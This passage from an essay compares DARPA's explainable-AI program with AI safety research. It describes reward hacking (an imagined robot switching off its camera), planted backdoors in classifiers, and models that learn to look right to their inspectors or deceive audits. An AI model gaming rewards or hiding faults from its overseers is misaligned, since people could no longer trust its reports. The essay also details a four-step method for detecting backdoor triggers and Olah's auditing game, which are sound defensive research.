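The remark is good evidence of the program managers' attitude but weak evidence about the danger. The program's user studies covered games, x-rays, photos and simulated driving, with systems too limited to show how a far more capable one would behave. The memory of 2015 should also be treated with some caution, because the introduction to DARPA's call didn't mention superintelligence. It cited the success of machine learning and the needs of the Defense Department.

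However, setting superintelligence aside did not separate XAI from safety research at the time. Amodei and colleagues also set it aside in 2016, because they thought that extreme scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative discussion and that researchers would make more progress by working on practical problems in existing machine learning.

### The user as a safeguard

DARPA's focus on trust overlapped with safety, because it wanted users to know when a system would fail. The test operators in its call for proposals had to work out how and when to use an autonomous system, including on missions that its designers had not anticipated. DARPA planned to assess a user's mental model partly by whether she could predict how to intervene. It also expected a system to convey its uncertainty and confidence, so that users would understand its weaknesses.

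An explanation can serve both trust and safety. One team worked with a simulated system that searched for lost hikers in a national park. If its explanations revealed that it ignored areas under dense trees, an operator could send people to search there, which might save a hiker's life.

Gunning had another reason to focus on the person supervising the system. He told TechTalks that Defense Department policy required people to supervise autonomous lethal systems. Improving supervisors' judgment was therefore a safety measure. But in later experiments, explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and a supervisor who does that is a poor safeguard.

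DARPA also divided the work among programs. Assured Autonomy, which grew out of XAI, aimed to keep the behavior of learning systems within set limits. The bank could, for example, bar its agent from lending to anyone who has just missed a payment. That limit would hold whatever the agent's goal, but it would block only the tricks that the bank had thought of in advance.

Another program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with attackers who design inputs to fool machine-learning systems. "Deception" here refers to these attacks, not to AI deceiving people, which worries many safety researchers.

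### Finding a planted backdoor

Carnegie Mellon's team came closest to studying a deceptive model. Someone who controls part of a classifier's training data can plant a backdoor in the classifier. For example, an attacker pastes a small patch, called the trigger, onto some photos of pandas and labels them "airplane". The trained classifier handles ordinary photos correctly but labels a panda with the patch an airplane.

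Turek credited the team with a tool for finding such classifiers, developed with TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence agencies' research office. His slide illustrates it with a "color trigger" and a "cropped trigger". These are the two kinds that Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, constructed, so theirs is almost certainly the method. It has four steps:

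1. The program builds a steadier version of the suspect classifier.
2. It alters a few test photos until the steadier version changes its answer.
3. A person looks at the altered photos for suspicious patches of color and makes a new trigger, either by cropping out a patch or by copying its color onto a plain square.
4. The program pastes the new trigger onto other photos. If most of them switch to the same label, someone has probably poisoned the classifier.

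The steadier version $g$ gives the label that the classifier $f$ would choose most often if someone kept adding random noise to the photo:

$$g(x)=\underset{c}{\arg\max}\;P\bigl(f(D(x+\delta))=c\bigr),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $\delta$ is the noise, $\sigma$ sets the noise's strength, and $D$ is a separate network that cleans up the noisy photo before it goes to $f$. This step matters because the changes that fool an ordinary network usually look like meaningless speckle, while those that fool the steadier version have visible shapes and colors, and in a poisoned classifier some of them resemble the trigger.

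The reconstructed triggers worked very well. On one classifier with two labels, the attacker's own trigger changed the answer for 91.6 percent of test photos, and a reconstructed trigger changed it for 98.8 percent. Similar patches had little effect on clean classifiers. Sun and colleagues concluded that a backdoor is not secret, since anyone with access to the classifier can find a way to exploit it.

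They also tested the method on 15 people with a background in computer science. After seeing 10 examples with the right answers, each person judged whether each of 50 classifiers was poisoned.

| What the group worked with | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Altered photos from the steadier version | 89% |
| Altered photos from the original classifier | 68% |
| Saliency maps of clean photos | 52% |

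Each group had only five people, but the gap between 89 and 52 percent is large. If half the classifiers were poisoned, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the saliency maps were nearly useless. Even perfectly faithful maps would have been nearly useless, because a clean photo does not contain the trigger.

The method finds triggers that are patches and doesn't directly apply to others, such as a photo filter or a slight warping of the image. When the trigger was the same black and white as the pandas, the altered photos no longer showed an obvious patch of color, although the researchers still made working triggers.

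The tool is good evidence that DARPA's program produced something useful for security. But the people who used it knew some machine learning and were looking for faults in a model they suspected, so they were not the end users DARPA had defined.

### What safety researchers wanted

Amodei and colleagues wanted to prevent accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, is an assessment of how much a correct explanation would help the robot's owner.

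| Problem | What the robot might do | What an explanation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster | A good clue, since it shows what the instructions left out |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it finds no mess | Very little, if it only reports that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because it can't ask about every object | Some help, if the owner has time to check the reasons |
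| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The reason, after the damage |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory the way it learned to clean an office | Some help, if it also reports that the place is unfamiliar |

DARPA's operators faced the last of these problems whenever conditions differed from the training. The middle rows matter most for the bank's agent, which had found an easy way to score well.

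XAI researchers did not set out to prevent accidents, and the best-known accident agenda of 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", did not treat explanation as one of its main problems. It mentions transparency, the question of how people can understand what complicated systems are doing, only in a list of related problems, along with privacy, fairness and security. It does briefly propose "goal transparency", which would train an agent to act so that an observer can easily infer what it is trying to do. The paper also treats trust as a result of building safer systems, because accidents could cause a "justified loss of trust".

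Chris Olah, one of its six authors, did want to look inside networks for the sake of safety. The researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's reasons in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post from November 2019, when Olah led a team at OpenAI. Hubinger wrote it after many exchanges with him but stressed that it was his own interpretation. The reasons, from most to least important, were:

- **Auditing.** Before releasing a model, its developers could check what it had learned, and throw it away and try again if they found something dangerous.
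- **Deliberate design.** Developers who understood why their models worked could plan new ones instead of relying on trial and error, much as engineers analyze a bridge before they build it.
- **Feedback on the process.** Developers could reward a model for reaching an answer in the right way, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work.
- **Microscopes.** People could train a model on data, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the model act.

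All four reasons concern the people who build AI, who were not the focus of DARPA's program. Gunning told TechTalks that other researchers were producing many tools to help developers understand their systems, "so I'm glad we didn't focus on that".

Olah also expected a different kind of explanation. He thought researchers might eventually translate a whole network into code that people could understand, even if it was as long as an operating system's. Hubinger contrasted this with research that only approximates what a network does in particular cases, which is a fair description of LIME.

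The methods sometimes overlapped, though. The MIT researchers on Raytheon BBN's team gave names to individual units, and an auditor could have used those names to look for units that should not have been there.

### The user and the auditor

A user mostly wants to know whether to accept a particular output, while an auditor who distrusts the model wants to know what it would do in situations she hasn't seen. Explaining one output at a time is a very slow way to learn how the model behaves in those situations.

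If a backdoor affects one photo in a million, an analyst who reads 200 explanations every working day would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years, to get through a million photos. An attacker can make the backdoor even harder to find by not using the trigger until the attack.

The auditor also needs to be able to rely on a test that finds no problem. If a heat map looks sensible, a user can reasonably go ahead with a routine decision, since most of the model's outputs are probably right anyway. But the auditor can't conclude that the model is sound, because researchers had already built discriminatory models that gave unbiased outputs whenever LIME or SHAP tested them.

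Good ratings from users do not help either, because, as Lipton had pointed out, a false explanation can be reassuring too.

Olah's team tried to address this with what it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change using only tools for inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes. The game tests whether a tool reliably finds problems, whereas DARPA's measures tested how an explanation affected its user.

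Even a good score in this game would not show that the tools work on an AI that is trying to deceive them. According to Hubinger, auditing could help a lot as long as the AI isn't doing that. In the game, the auditor competes against a researcher who plants a fault in an image classifier, but the classifier itself does nothing to hide the fault. Olah and his colleagues acknowledged that using the tools in training adds another risk, because a model rewarded for looking right to its inspectors may learn to look right without being right.

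### The 2025 plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which calls for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness. ARI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department were to be partners. The program is one of roughly 125 to 150 actions in the plan, by Justin Curl's count.

The subject had moved toward what Olah wanted, since the plan concerns large language models and whether anyone, including their makers, understands them. Breaking Defense quoted the plan's statement that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". According to the plan, this unpredictability makes it hard to use advanced AI in defense and wherever lives are at stake, which is still much like DARPA's reasoning in 2016.

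The AI Action Plan never uses the words "AI safety". *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, pointed out that the Trump administration disliked the concept and had renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the plan has sections on interpretability, control and monitoring for unforeseen risks, which led the firm to ask whether this was AI safety by another name. For interpretability and control, it largely was, because safety researchers had been working on both for years.

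Progress since then has been slow. The House Science Committee (2026) prepared questions for a January hearing on how the White House was coordinating federal agencies' work on the plan and what made the plan hard to carry out.

In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, a program to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions by logical steps that a person or another program can check (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). This would bring back some of the readability of the old expert systems. DARPA wants proofs of how the combined systems behave because it thinks systems built mainly on machine learning offer weak assurance. The announcement does not present CLARA as a response to the Action Plan.

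AI Forge, a joint NSF and DARPA program that works closely with CAISI, fits the plan better. According to the news roundup *All AI News and AI Intelligence*, its goal is AI that is more reliable and predictable when the stakes are high, secure against adversaries, and "understandable to its operators". It asked university researchers to describe, by 22 June 2026, what they could contribute, so eleven months after the plan it was still finding out who could do the research.

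DARPA is still interested in trust. In April 2026 the contractor CoVar (2026) announced a DARPA award for software that adapts AI to the characteristics of individual decision-makers. CoVar's chief technology officer said a lack of human trust was still holding back AI in critical systems, and the company hopes to make people more willing to delegate difficult decisions to AI.
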